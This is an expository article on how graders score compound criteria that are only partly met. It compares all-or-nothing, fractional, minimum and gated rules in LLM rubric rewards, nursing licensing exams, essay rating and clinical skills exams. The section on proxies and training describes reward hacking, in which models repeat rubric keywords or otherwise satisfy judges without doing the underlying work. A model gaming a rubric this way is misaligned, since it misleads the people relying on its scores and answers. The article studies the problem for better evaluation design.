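# How graders should score compound requirements that are only partly met

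## Compound requirements and the ways to score them

A compound requirement is a single grading criterion that a piece of work meets only if it does two or more things. Examiners, inspectors and the companies that train language models use such criteria. For example, a patient on a blood thinner tells a chatbot that she has started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. A doctor has written that a good reply "advises stopping ibuprofen, gives bleeding risk as the reason, and says to call a doctor the same day". The chatbot tells her to stop the ibuprofen and phone her doctor today, but does not mention bleeding. The reply meets two of the three parts, and two graders who agree on which parts it meets can still give it scores as far apart as zero and 0.87, depending on the rule they apply.

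Criteria like this one are normally part of a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a piece of work. Guides to rubric writing tend to treat compound criteria as a fault. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls them "bundled" and gives the example of ten points for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging. It exempts items whose subparts carry their own points, so the fault is mainly the lack of a rule for scoring a partly complete answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and instructs the language model that writes its rubrics to put one thing in each criterion. Its example of a bad criterion, which it splits into two, says that George Washington was the first US president and that he served two terms.

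### What the grader judges, and how the verdicts combine

A grader chooses whether to give a compound requirement a single verdict or judge each part separately, and how to turn the verdicts into a score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of language models trained on medical rubrics, similarly separates the criteria, which determine what a judge checks, from the aggregation, which turns the verdicts into a number.

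Part-by-part judgment can be combined with either all-or-nothing scoring or partial credit, though discussions of the subject often list the three side by side as options. A grader who judges three parts "yes, no, yes" still needs a rule to turn those verdicts into a score. The score is zero if the rule requires every part and two thirds if it takes an average. A grader can also give partial credit without judging each part, by reading the whole requirement and giving it seven out of ten.

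All four pairings of the two choices are in use. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, uses a single verdict and gives full credit or none. Under its instructions, reprinted in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the language model judge (the model that decides whether a reply meets a criterion) must return "false" if any part of an item is missing. One of the prompts in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also uses a single verdict but allows partial credit. The judge returns a whole number from 0 to 10, where 1 to 9 mean partial satisfaction. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, uses separate verdicts and gives credit for the fraction of criteria met. One of its questions has three criteria, and an answer that describes ATP as an energy source and names the proteins, but doesn't explain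 how the crossbridges detach, scores 6.67 out of 10.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a formula for the remaining pairing, separate verdicts with full credit or none. It multiplies the verdicts in a group of related criteria, so a single zero makes the group's score zero. In the study's main method, however, the judge reads one description containing all the conditions and returns one verdict, so there is nothing to multiply. The two procedures would always agree if the judge were perfect. Real judges make mistakes, and mistakes in three verdicts on single conditions affect the score differently from a mistake in one verdict on all three.

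### Four rules for combining verdicts

Give each part *i* a score *s<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*. A yes-or-no verdict is a score of 1 or 0. The four common rules are then:

- All parts: the score is 1 if every *s<sub>i</sub>* = 1, and otherwise 0. With yes-or-no verdicts this equals the product *s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub> × … × *s<sub>n</sub>*.
- Weighted fraction: the score is Σ*w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*.
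- Minimum: the score is the smallest *s<sub>i</sub>*.
- Gate: the score is *g* × Σ*w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*, where *g* is 0 if a chosen part fails and 1 if it passes.

The table applies these scoring methods to the ibuprofen requirement, with equal weights and the advice to stop as the gate. The second row is for a grader who gives half credit for a vague reason, such as "it could be risky for you".

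| Reply | All parts | Fraction | Minimum | Gate on "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the reason | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Gives a vague reason | 0 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Omits the advice to stop | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Meets all three parts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum and the all-parts rule always agree when each part gets a yes-or-no verdict, but they can differ when a part can be half met. The fraction gives 0.67 both to a reply that leaves out the explanation and to one that doesn't tell the patient to stop taking the pills. Weights help a little. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If the advice and the phone call are essential and the explanation is important, the reply without the explanation scores 2.0/2.7, or 0.74. If the explanation is optional, that reply scores 0.87.

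Gates come in several designs. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, describes a manufacturing task in which the agent's cutting program earns credit for the similarity of the finished shape only if it passes a collision check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole score to zero if any essential criterion scores below half, or if two or more score at least half but less than full. If all three ibuprofen parts were essential, an answer with no reason would score zero, and one with a vague reason would score 0.83. An answer with both a vague reason and a vague "call your doctor soon" would also score zero.

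The rules also differ in how much an improvement raises the score. Suppose a chatbot meets the three parts independently, with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>, where *p*<sub>2</sub> is its chance of giving the reason. Under an equal-weight fraction, the expected score is the average of the three, so raising *p*<sub>2</sub> by ten points adds 3.3 points regardless of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>. Under the all-parts rule, the expected score is the product *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub>, so the same rise adds ten points times *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub>. That is 8.1 points if the chatbot gets the advice and the phone call each right nine times in ten, and 0.1 points if it gets each right one time in ten. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives this result for groups of any size: meeting one part adds almost nothing to the expected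 score if the rest of the group is likely to fail, and close to the group's full weight if the rest is likely to be met.

### Kinds of compound requirement

The word "and" covers several different relations between parts, and some requirements are compound without containing it.

Independent items are the simplest kind of compound requirement. Each part would make a sensible criterion alone, as with Washington's presidency and his two terms. Splitting them still takes care. Shen and colleagues put Washington's name in both of their new criteria, so a reply that reads "the first president served two terms" fails both. It is penalized twice for omitting the name, even though it is correct about the terms.

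Jointly necessary parts are useful only together. For example, a criterion might require that the reply "states how much paracetamol to take and how long to wait between doses". The reply "one gram at a time, and no more than four grams a day" is a hard case. A careful reader could work out a six-hour interval from it, but a less careful one could take all four grams within a few hours. A grader who fails the reply for not stating the interval has the better case, because the point of stating one is to prevent that mistake.

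When a requirement asks for a claim and its reason, one part depends on the other. The ibuprofen requirement contains such a pair, and the reply that is difficult to score is "stop the ibuprofen, because it doesn't mix with your blood thinner". The reason is true, but it leaves out the risk of bleeding, which anyone who knows the drugs will infer and the patient may not. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly credited a criterion. They filed responses that skipped a conjunct or listed too few items under "partial compound", but put missing rationales under a separate heading for absent content that the judge had treated as present. A criterion with a claim and a reason also has two parts, so their figure for compound failures is probably an underestimate.

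Any valid item can count toward a requirement such as "lists at least three symptoms", but items may overlap. "Fever, a high temperature and chills" contains three phrases but arguably only two symptoms. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) tells its judge that "exactly", "at least" and "every" are not interchangeable, and the choice among them determines whether a fractional score makes sense. If the criterion is "at least three symptoms", an answer with two naturally scores two thirds. If it is "exactly three examples", an answer with four fails because it has too many, which a score based on the share of items found can't reflect.

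Conditional parts apply only in some replies. Suppose the ibuprofen requirement had a fourth part: "if the reply suggests another painkiller, it gives the maximum daily dose". The chatbot suggested no other painkiller. In formal logic, a conditional is true when its condition is false, so the reply without the reason now scores three quarters, with credit for a part that didn't apply. A grader can instead drop the part from the count, which leaves two thirds. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) does this, dividing its 100 points among only the applicable criteria. Or the grader can award nothing and keep the part in the denominator, for a score of one half. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that sets an untriggered criterion to zero. This suits the paper's example,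 a penalty for leaving out a disclaimer, which shouldn't apply when the reply gives no clinical advice. But when a criterion carries positive points, the same formula marks a reply down for a condition that never arose.

Finally, a list after "such as" is usually not a compound requirement, though it looks like one. Under the HealthBench instructions, a reply that mentions only cramps meets a criterion about side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", although cramps are not on the list. The version that Mahmoud and colleagues use has a harder example. The criterion is about practical "ways" to save electricity at home, followed by three illustrations, and a reply that mentions only LED bulbs passes. A grader who read the plural literally would require at least two ways. Shen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "any of the following" before the names of three Nobel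 laureates.

### A test for partial credit

A fractional score is accurate only if each part of the requirement adds the same value whether or not the reply meets the other part. Let *v*(A) be the value of a reply that meets only part A, *v*(B) the value of one that meets only part B, and *v*(AB) the value of one that meets both, with a reply that meets neither worth zero. The condition is then *v*(AB) = *v*(A) + *v*(B), and the parts' weights must be proportional to *v*(A) and *v*(B).

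Washington's presidency and his two terms come close to satisfying this. The paracetamol dose and interval do not. Together they are worth a good deal, but the dose alone is worth very little, so half credit overstates its value. A part can also do harm on its own. Suppose a criterion requires a reply to tell a patient to stop her blood thinner before an operation and restart it afterwards. A reply that gives only the first instruction could leave her unprotected against clots for weeks. Fractional credit would reward this dangerous reply, and even the all-parts rule is lenient, since it gives the reply the same zero as one that doesn't mention the blood thinner. Half credit can also be too low. If a criterion requires the clinic's phone number and email address, either one will probably be enough for the patient to reach the clinic.

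Some rubrics do score below zero. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* gives 1 for a criterion met, 0.5 for a partial answer, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error, though the total for a dimension cannot fall below zero. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which tests factual completeness, also has its judge separate answers that miss a requirement from answers that contradict it. Both schemes catch false statements, but neither would catch the blood thinner case, where the half that the reply includes is correct and the danger comes from the half it leaves out. Catching that danger requires a rule for scoring the parts together.

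The test gives a mixed result for the ibuprofen reply. A patient who stops the pills and phones her doctor has most of what she needed. Without the reason, she may take another anti-inflammatory next week, so the omission matters, but zero is far too low a score and two thirds is perhaps a little low. A reply that explains the bleeding risk and says to call the doctor, but never says to stop, is worth clearly less, yet fractional scoring also gives it two thirds. A gate on the advice to stop can separate the two replies, but it gives the second no credit for sending her to a doctor.

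Lv and colleagues link criteria in a graph and discount a criterion when one that it depends on has failed. The criterion keeps 0.6 of its credit if the dependence is weak and 0.2 if it is strong. If the reason depends strongly on the advice, the reply without the advice earns 0 for the advice, 0.2 for the reason and 1 for the phone call, an average of 0.4. This rule falls between a plain fraction, which would keep all the credit, and a hard gate, which would keep none. It requires a person or a model to identify which parts depend on which, and a wrong link would distort the score.

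*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues against fractional credit on the same grounds. With equal weights, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earns no more than a reminder to drink water, so a reply can make up for missing the first by adding the second. In clinical protocols, meeting one requirement cannot make up for failing another within the same phase of care. This is a strong argument about medicine but a weaker one for strict all-or-nothing scoring, since graded credit for a whole group of related criteria did about as well in the study's own experiments.

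### Three meanings of a half score

A score of 0.5 on a compound requirement can mean three things. The reply may meet half of the parts, such as one of two. It may only half meet a part, as with the vague reason in the table. Or the grader may not know whether the reply meets the requirement.

A single score often combines the first two. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, one model's reply was graded on seven criteria. It met one, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (1 + 1.5 + 0)/7, or 35.71 out of 100. The score does not show whether the reply covered every point incompletely or covered a few fully and omitted the rest, and these problems would need different corrections.

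A language model judge can express doubt by reporting a probability instead of a verdict. The score is usually computed from *D* = log P(yes) − log P(no), using the probabilities the judge assigns to the two answers. The logistic function turns *D* into a number between 0 and 1, and a judge that leans neither way gives *D* = 0 and a score of 0.5. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such scores with yes-or-no verdicts on a dataset with known correct labels, using the small model Mistral-7B as judge. The probability scores put a whole group of answers in the right order 74.6% of the time, compared with 31.4% for the verdicts. The gap is partly due to the measure, which counts ties as errors, because yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties. Still, the judge's doubt evidently carries some information about quality.

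Fan and colleagues point out that a judge separates good from bad answers by a wide margin on some criteria and a narrow one on others. When a grader averages the raw scores, the criteria with wide margins count for more, even if their official weights are equal. In the ibuprofen case, a judge might be very sure about "stop taking it" but hesitant about whether a remark amounts to a reason, so the reason would count for less in the total even though nobody had decided that it should. But forcing the margins of the raw scores to be equal lowered the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the rescaling also magnified the noise on the criteria with narrow margins.

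Which rule makes sense depends partly on what a half score means. Suppose each of the three parts scores 0.9. If the scores are probabilities that each part is met, and the judge's doubts are independent, the chance that the reply meets all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If they are degrees of completion, the product has no obvious interpretation, and the minimum or the average, both 0.9, describes the reply better. A second grader or a better judge can often settle a doubt about whether a part is met, but neither can make a vague reason in the reply more specific.

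### Proxies, exploitation and training on rubric scores

A rubric score is a measurable proxy for the quality people want. Exploitation, called reward hacking in machine learning, means raising the score without a matching rise in that quality. Mahmoud and colleagues separate two ways this happens with rubrics. The judge may wrongly credit a criterion that stronger judges reject, which is false credit, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important. Both can happen with a compound requirement. A careless judge may see the advice and the phone call and pass the whole ibuprofen criterion. Even if the judge scores by fraction and correctly awards two thirds, that may be enough to win, and then anyone trying to raise the score has little reason to supply the rest. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a cruder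 form, in which a model repeats the rubric's keywords, for instance by declaring that it has ensured safety, without doing what they describe.

The pressure to exploit a scoring rule is greatest when the score is used to train the model. Reinforcement learning makes outputs with a high reward more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often compute the reward by checking the answer or running tests. For open-ended questions, developers increasingly take it from a rubric. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, the model in training produced 16 answers, and a judge scored each answer. They tried two ways of combining the criteria into a single reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge rules on each criterion and the reward is the weighted fraction met. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric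 and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, their best version did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than training with ratings from a judge that had no rubric. Shan and Shao cite technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as evidence that commercial developers now use rubric-like criteria in production systems.

Many of these projects update the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which rewards an answer for being better than the other answers sampled for the same prompt. If the answers in a group have rewards *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R<sub>G</sub>*, then answer *i* receives the advantage

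*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Shen and colleagues use a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. In both versions, an answer's absolute score matters less than its distance from the other scores in the group, and a group with identical scores gives no signal about which answer to prefer. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues for this reason against reducing partial credit to a pass or a fail.

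The combination rule can change what a model learns from a group of four sampled replies. If the ibuprofen requirement is the only criterion, and three replies omit the reason while the fourth omits both the reason and the phone call, fractional scoring gives rewards of 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. The first three replies each get an advantage of about +0.58, so training makes replies without a reason more likely. Under the all-parts rule, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If one of the three included the reason, fractional scoring would give it an advantage of +1.41, the two replies that omit only the reason zero, and the worst reply −1.41. The all-parts rule would give the complete reply +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each, even though one of them also omits the phone call.

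## How examiners score essays, exam questions and clinical skills

Human examiners often have to score work that meets only part of a requirement, and their rules vary by type of test. Essay raters usually give one mark for several qualities at once. In the US nursing licensing exam, questions with several correct answers are scored with fixed formulas. Medical schools test clinical skills with checklists, overall ratings or both.

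### Essays and band descriptors

An essay rater can score holistically, with one mark for overall quality, or analytically, with separate marks for categories such as organization and grammar. Analytic scoring resembles part-by-part judgment, but the categories are often compound themselves. Each category has band descriptors, which briefly describe the work expected at each level, and a single descriptor may combine several qualities. The rater then has to choose one mark for an essay that has only some of those qualities.

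*Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test* (Lumley, 2002) studied how raters make that choice. The test was the Special Test of English Proficiency, which asylum seekers in Australia had to pass to qualify for a special class of permanent visa. Candidates wrote two short texts, and raters marked each from 0 to 5 in four categories. One category, "task fulfilment and appropriacy", covered relevance to the task, clarity of meaning and choice of vocabulary. To earn a 4 in this category, a text had to relate generally to the context, with few confusions of meaning and mostly effective vocabulary.

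In these descriptors, the three qualities rise together from one level to the next, so no level describes a text that is perfectly clear but off topic. Level 1 comes closest, covering a text that is either entirely inappropriate to the context or mostly incomprehensible. Taken literally, level 1 works like the minimum rule, because one very bad quality is enough for a very low mark.

Lumley chose four experienced raters with records of consistent marking from a pool of 65. Each marked 24 scripts normally and then another 24 while thinking aloud. He wanted the raters to talk about difficulties, so he picked scripts whose original marks a statistical model had flagged as surprising. The study can therefore show what goes wrong when raters use a bundled descriptor, but not how often it happens.

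The raters mostly kept to the scale, and 89% of their 3,747 comments on scoring concerned features that it mentions. They also tended to consider the features grouped under task fulfilment separately. Of 781 comments on task fulfilment, 255 were about relevance alone and 95 about clarity alone, while only 37 dealt with both together. One rater remarked that "you tend to end up dividing those two". She still had to combine them to reach a mark, and the four raters did this in different ways.

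Trained raters disagreed most clearly over a task that asked candidates to enter a competition by describing the house they would like to win. Two candidates instead explained why they deserved to win one. Rater 1 found the first text completely comprehensible but gave both texts a 1 for task fulfilment because they did not answer the task, although she thought this rather harsh. Rater 2 gave the first text a 2 and the second a 3, apparently because the second was longer. Rater 3 had no complaint about relevance but worried about clarity. Rater 4 accepted the first text as relevant but gave the second a 2 in every category.

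Raters who agree about the parts can still produce a spread like this if they combine them differently. Suppose a text deserves 1 for relevance, 5 for clarity and 4 for vocabulary. A rater who takes the minimum would give it 1, while one who takes the average would give it 3.3. Rater 1 treated relevance as what Lumley calls a hurdle, which is close to a gate. Rater 3 sometimes did the same with clarity. She thought the ideas in another text were worth a 4 but gave it a 3 because its meaning was not clear enough. Rater 2's mark of 3 is near the average, but she reached it by comparing the two scripts rather than weighing the three qualities.

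The test's developers had expected trouble over relevance. They discussed it in training and gave the raters notes that encouraged tolerance, including the advice that a text was acceptable as long as it had something to do with the topic. Rater 2 read this advice aloud and still marked the text down. Lumley doubts that better wording would remove such conflicts, because any scale has to simplify. He is probably right about wording that only describes each level in more detail, but a combination rule, such as one stating that a text on the wrong task can earn at most 2, would have left Rater 2 with much less to puzzle over.

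Separate marks also don't stop an overall impression from affecting every category. In Lumley's study, Rater 3 read a short text that matched the description of a 4 for task fulfilment, but she felt it was too short to deserve that mark. The scale did not mention length, so she looked for a place to take marks off in one category after another. She gave the text 4, 3, 4 and 3, partly because of a couple of spelling errors. Lumley concludes that raters often form an impression first and then use the descriptors to justify a mark. Erdosy (2001) quotes an earlier researcher, Vaughan, who makes the similar point that raters do not apply a fixed mental grid uniformly to every essay.

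Even so, the marks that pairs of raters gave in the think-aloud session correlated at 0.71 to 0.91. A correlation across all texts can hide disagreement about texts with uneven qualities. Raters who use different rules, such as an average, a minimum or a hurdle, will disagree about these texts but still agree about a text that is equally good in every respect.

### Three scoring rules in a nursing exam

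When an exam question has a fixed list of options, a computer can identify which parts of an answer are right without interpretation, but the exam board still has to decide how much each part is worth. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) had to decide this when it revised the NCLEX, the exam that nurses in the United States must pass for a license. The old exam gave one point for a completely correct answer and nothing for any other. The revised exam, the Next Generation NCLEX, includes questions that ask candidates to fill in a table with as many as 15 boxes. Dickison (2021), then NCSBN's chief operating officer, argued in *Next Generation NCLEX (NGN) Forum Video Transcript* that all-or-nothing scoring of such a table would be unfair and hard to defend in court. NCSBN's slides from after the launch (2023) list partial credit among the new exam's main features.

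Dickison and Houchen (2021), in *Next Generation NCLEX® Updates*, describe three rules:

- 0/1 scoring adds a point for each correct choice and takes nothing off for a wrong one. NCSBN uses it when the question states how many options to select and the software won't accept more.
- Plus/minus scoring adds a point for each correct choice and subtracts one for each wrong choice, with a minimum of zero for the question. It applies when candidates may select as many options as they like.
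- Rationale scoring gives a point only when a set of linked answers is entirely correct.

In Dickison's example, a candidate has to pick the North American countries from a list and chooses France, Mexico and Canada. Out of a maximum of three points, the candidate earns two under 0/1 scoring, one under plus/minus scoring and none under the old all-or-nothing rule. The table gives the points for some other answers to a question with six options, three of them correct. Its all-or-nothing column also has a maximum of three, so that the scores can be compared.

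| Options selected | All-or-nothing | 0/1 | Plus/minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two correct | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two correct, one wrong | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| One correct, two wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All six | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The last row shows why NCSBN limits the number of selections under 0/1 scoring. Without a limit, a candidate could earn full marks by ticking every box. Plus/minus scoring needs no limit because wrong choices cancel right ones. In effect, it marks each option as a true-or-false statement, then subtracts the credit a blank answer would earn for leaving the wrong options unticked.

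Rationale scoring is for answers that depend on each other. Houchen gives the sentence "The nurse should question the order for _____ because of the client's _____." Suppose the client takes a blood thinner, and a candidate fills the blanks with "ibuprofen" and "hay fever". The drug is right, but the reason is wrong. This answer would earn one point out of two under 0/1 scoring and zero under plus/minus scoring, because the error would cancel the correct choice. The exam uses rationale scoring for such sentences, so the answer earns zero out of one point.

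A score of zero is easier to defend here than for the chatbot that left out the bleeding risk, because the chatbot's advice still helped the patient. An exam is meant to test whether a nurse will recognize the next dangerous prescription. A right answer with a wrong reason may be a lucky guess, and it is weak evidence that she will.

According to a handout from the University of Maryland School of Nursing (2021), a sentence with one cause and two effects is worth two points. A candidate who gets the cause and only one effect right earns one point, and a candidate who gets the cause wrong earns nothing, even if the effects are right.

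The NCLEX does not turn these points into a percentage. It puts candidates and questions on a common scale by means of the Rasch model, in which a candidate of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>).

A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one who is 1.1 units above it has a 75% chance. For questions worth several points, NCSBN uses an extension called the partial credit model, which applies the same formula to each step, so the chance of earning two points instead of one depends on the difficulty of that step. The model then compares a total score with what candidates of each ability usually earn on the same questions. Unlike a simple percentage, this accounts for points that are easy to get by guessing. Williams and Betts (2025) explain the method in *Future Enhancement* for the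 REx-PN, another NCSBN exam, which the organization scheduled to move from all-or-nothing scoring to partial credit in January 2026.

To test the new questions, NCSBN added a research section to the end of the old exam. More than 600,000 nurses took part, and Dickison reports that over 340,000 of them completed every question and passed a statistical check for effort. Results on the new questions correlated more strongly with candidates' final scores than results on the old ones did, and each case-study question yielded three to four times as much information about ability. Partial credit may explain only part of these large gains, because the new questions also differ from the old in content and format. The accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions stayed at 95%, the level NCSBN already required.

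### Partial credit, difficulty and the pass mark

Scoring the same answers under different rules gives a fairer comparison. Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) did this in *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, using exams that dental students in Göttingen had already taken. They applied 41 scoring rules to two kinds of question. In one, the student selects a stated number of correct options from a list (48 questions, 1,931 answers). In the other, the student marks each of five or six statements as true or false (18 questions, 828 answers). The table gives the average scores under three of the rules.

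| Rule | Selection questions | True-or-false sets |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Fraction right minus fraction wrong | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Fraction right | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The pass mark at Göttingen is 0.6. On an exam made up only of the true-or-false sets, the average student would fail under all-or-nothing scoring but pass comfortably with the same answers under either of the other rules.

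Subtracting the wrong answers matters less than it appears to in the middle row. Students had to mark every statement, so a student who gets a fraction *f* right gets 1 − *f* wrong and scores 2*f* − 1. This ranks students the same way as the plain fraction, and an exam board could undo the difference by moving the pass mark. A penalty changes the order only if students can leave statements blank or if the score can't fall below zero. All-or-nothing scoring does change the order, because a student who makes one mistake in each of five sets scores zero on all of them, while one who makes all five mistakes in a single set loses only that set.

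Mistakes in the Göttingen exams clustered to some extent. Students got 51% of the sets completely right. If they had judged each statement independently and been right 86% of the time, they would have got between 41% and 47%, depending on the number of statements. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore somewhat less harsh than multiplying the averages would suggest.

The rule also determines how much a student must know to pass. Kanzow and colleagues give the example of ordinary multiple-choice questions with five options, where a student who knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 60% on average. For a similar calculation with sets of five true-or-false statements, suppose a student knows each statement with probability *k* and otherwise guesses, with an even chance of being right. The student then marks each statement correctly with probability (1 + *k*)/2. If the score is the fraction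 marked correctly, an average of 60% requires *k* = 0.2, which means knowing a fifth of the material. If the student earns credit only for getting all five right, the same average requires ((1 + *k*)/2)<sup>5</sup> = 0.6, which gives *k* = 0.81, or about four fifths of the material.

No rule for awarding partial credit has become standard. In *Relation between examinees' true knowledge and examination scores*, Schmidt, Raupach and colleagues (2021) reviewed the methods for scoring true-or-false sets and found no consensus on which is best. According to the survey *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, German dental schools score questions with several answers in various ways, though none uses negative marks. *Defining a Partial Credit Scoring Model for Multiple Response Test Items* proposes that experts first decide which combinations of answers deserve partial credit.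 This makes sense where one correct option is worth little without another, as with a dose and the interval between doses.

Several studies find that partial credit measures ability more precisely than right-or-wrong scoring. In *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys controlled how much partial information people had, and found that scores based on the probabilities or rankings people gave the options were more reliable than right-or-wrong scores. A second experiment, with vocabulary questions, had the same result. In *Model Penskoran Partial Credit*, Wasis simulated sets of true-or-false statements and found that a weighted partial credit model estimated ability more accurately than right-or-wrong scoring, and that accuracy improved as the number of score levels rose. These results are to be expected, since all-or-nothing scoring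 gives a student with four out of five statements right the same score as a student with none right.

But a score can be a very reliable estimate of how many separate facts a student knows and still be a poor measure of whether she can put them together. With the rationale rule for the nursing exam, NCSBN deliberately gives up some information about partial knowledge to test whether candidates can connect a finding with its cause.

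### Checklists and overall ratings of clinical skills

Medical schools test practical skills in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a format that dates from the 1970s. Students move through a series of timed stations, carrying out a task at each one, such as examining a patient's heart or taking a history from an actor. An examiner can score a station with a checklist, marking each action as done or not done and adding up the marks. Alternatively, the examiner can give a global rating, which scores the performance as a whole on a scale such as novice to expert. In rubric terms, both methods allow partial credit, but the examiner gives a verdict on each part with a checklist and a single verdict on the whole with a global rating.

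Critics charge that checklists reward thoroughness over competence. An experienced doctor may need only a few well-chosen questions to diagnose a patient with chest pain. A student who works through a memorized list of 20 questions gets a higher checklist score, even if she doesn't understand the answers. If the critics are right, global ratings should rise with experience more steadily than checklist scores do, and early comparisons suggested that they did.

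Some later evidence also counts against checklists. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared scores from a checklist, a nine-item competency scale and a global rating for the same 144 doctors' performances. The global rating correlated at 0.85 with the competency scale but only 0.19 with the checklist. Scores on a written knowledge test correlated modestly with the global rating (0.27) and not significantly with the checklist. The low correlations are hard to interpret because the checklist was also the least reliable of the three, and a noisy score correlates poorly with everything. The checklist may have rewarded useless thoroughness, or the examiners may have filled it in inconsistently. The 0.85 needs some caution too, since an examiner's general impression can influence both the global rating and the competency scale, as it influenced Lumley's essay raters.

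Pell, Homer and Fuller, in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, looked at cases in which a student has a strong checklist score and a poor global grade, or the reverse. These mismatches are useful to an exam board because a student who completed nearly every step but left the examiner unconvinced needs different teaching from one who seemed capable but skipped half the steps. A single combined score would hide this difference.

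Other studies are more favorable to checklists. A 2015 systematic review by Ilgen and colleagues, discussed in Sherbino's *A Checklist Manifesto*, covered studies that used both checklists and global ratings in simulated settings. It found stronger evidence for checklists than earlier work had suggested. In *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating*, doctors in training handled simulated pediatric emergencies. Scores on both instruments rose slightly but significantly with years of training, and agreement between raters was above 0.9 for both.

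Checklist design seems to matter a good deal. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound. The checklist and the global rating both separated physicians by level of expertise, and the checklist had the highest reliability. Its items used a five-point scale, and the researchers suggest this may explain why their results differed from those of earlier studies, which usually marked a step as either done or not done. An expert who performs a step smoothly and a student who barely manages it get the same tick on a yes-or-no item, but a five-point item can give them different scores. However, the physicians all examined the same healthy volunteer, so the test did not show whether they could find a disease.

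Changing what the checklist contains answers the charge more directly. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) contrasts checklists that try to cover everything with checklists of items that help distinguish between competing diagnoses. For example, asking whether chest pain comes on with exertion or with breathing helps distinguish angina from an inflamed lining of the lung, while asking about childhood illnesses usually doesn't. The paper cites earlier research on physical examinations in which shorter, more selective checklists gave scores that generalized better.

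On this evidence, the criticism applies to long checklists of equally weighted, yes-or-no items, and much less to part-by-part scoring in general. A student gains from asking 20 questions only if the list gives a mark for each. Even a well-chosen list can miss the order and timing of what a doctor does, but an examiner's overall judgment can take these into account. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* points out that checklists often don't reveal why a student performed badly, and that global ratings are open to subjectivity and bias. Using both gives an exam board some protection against the faults of each.

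### How candidates adapt to the rules

Candidates learn how an exam awards marks, and teachers help them. Jimenez (2023), a psychometrician writing for the publisher Elsevier, gives test-taking tips for each of the three NCLEX scoring rules and recommends that nursing teachers coach their students on them. Such coaching can make scores more accurate, because a student who doesn't know that wrong choices lose marks may score below her real ability. But it becomes exploitation when it raises the score of someone who knows no more than before.

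On the question with six options, three of them correct, a candidate who knows nothing about the subject and picks three at random has a 1 in 20 chance of a completely right answer. She therefore earns 5% of the marks on average under all-or-nothing scoring. The same guess earns an average of 50% under 0/1 scoring and 20% under plus/minus scoring. The plus/minus average is 20% because the score can't fall below zero, so lucky guesses add more than unlucky ones take away.

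Dickison says that partial credit reduces the effect of random guessing and gaming, but he gives no figures for either. Both partial-credit rules actually give a guesser more raw marks than all-or-nothing scoring does. His claim is more plausible for the final estimate of ability, because the partial credit model compares a candidate's total with the totals of others on the same questions, and because under all-or-nothing scoring a single lucky guess can score as much as complete knowledge.

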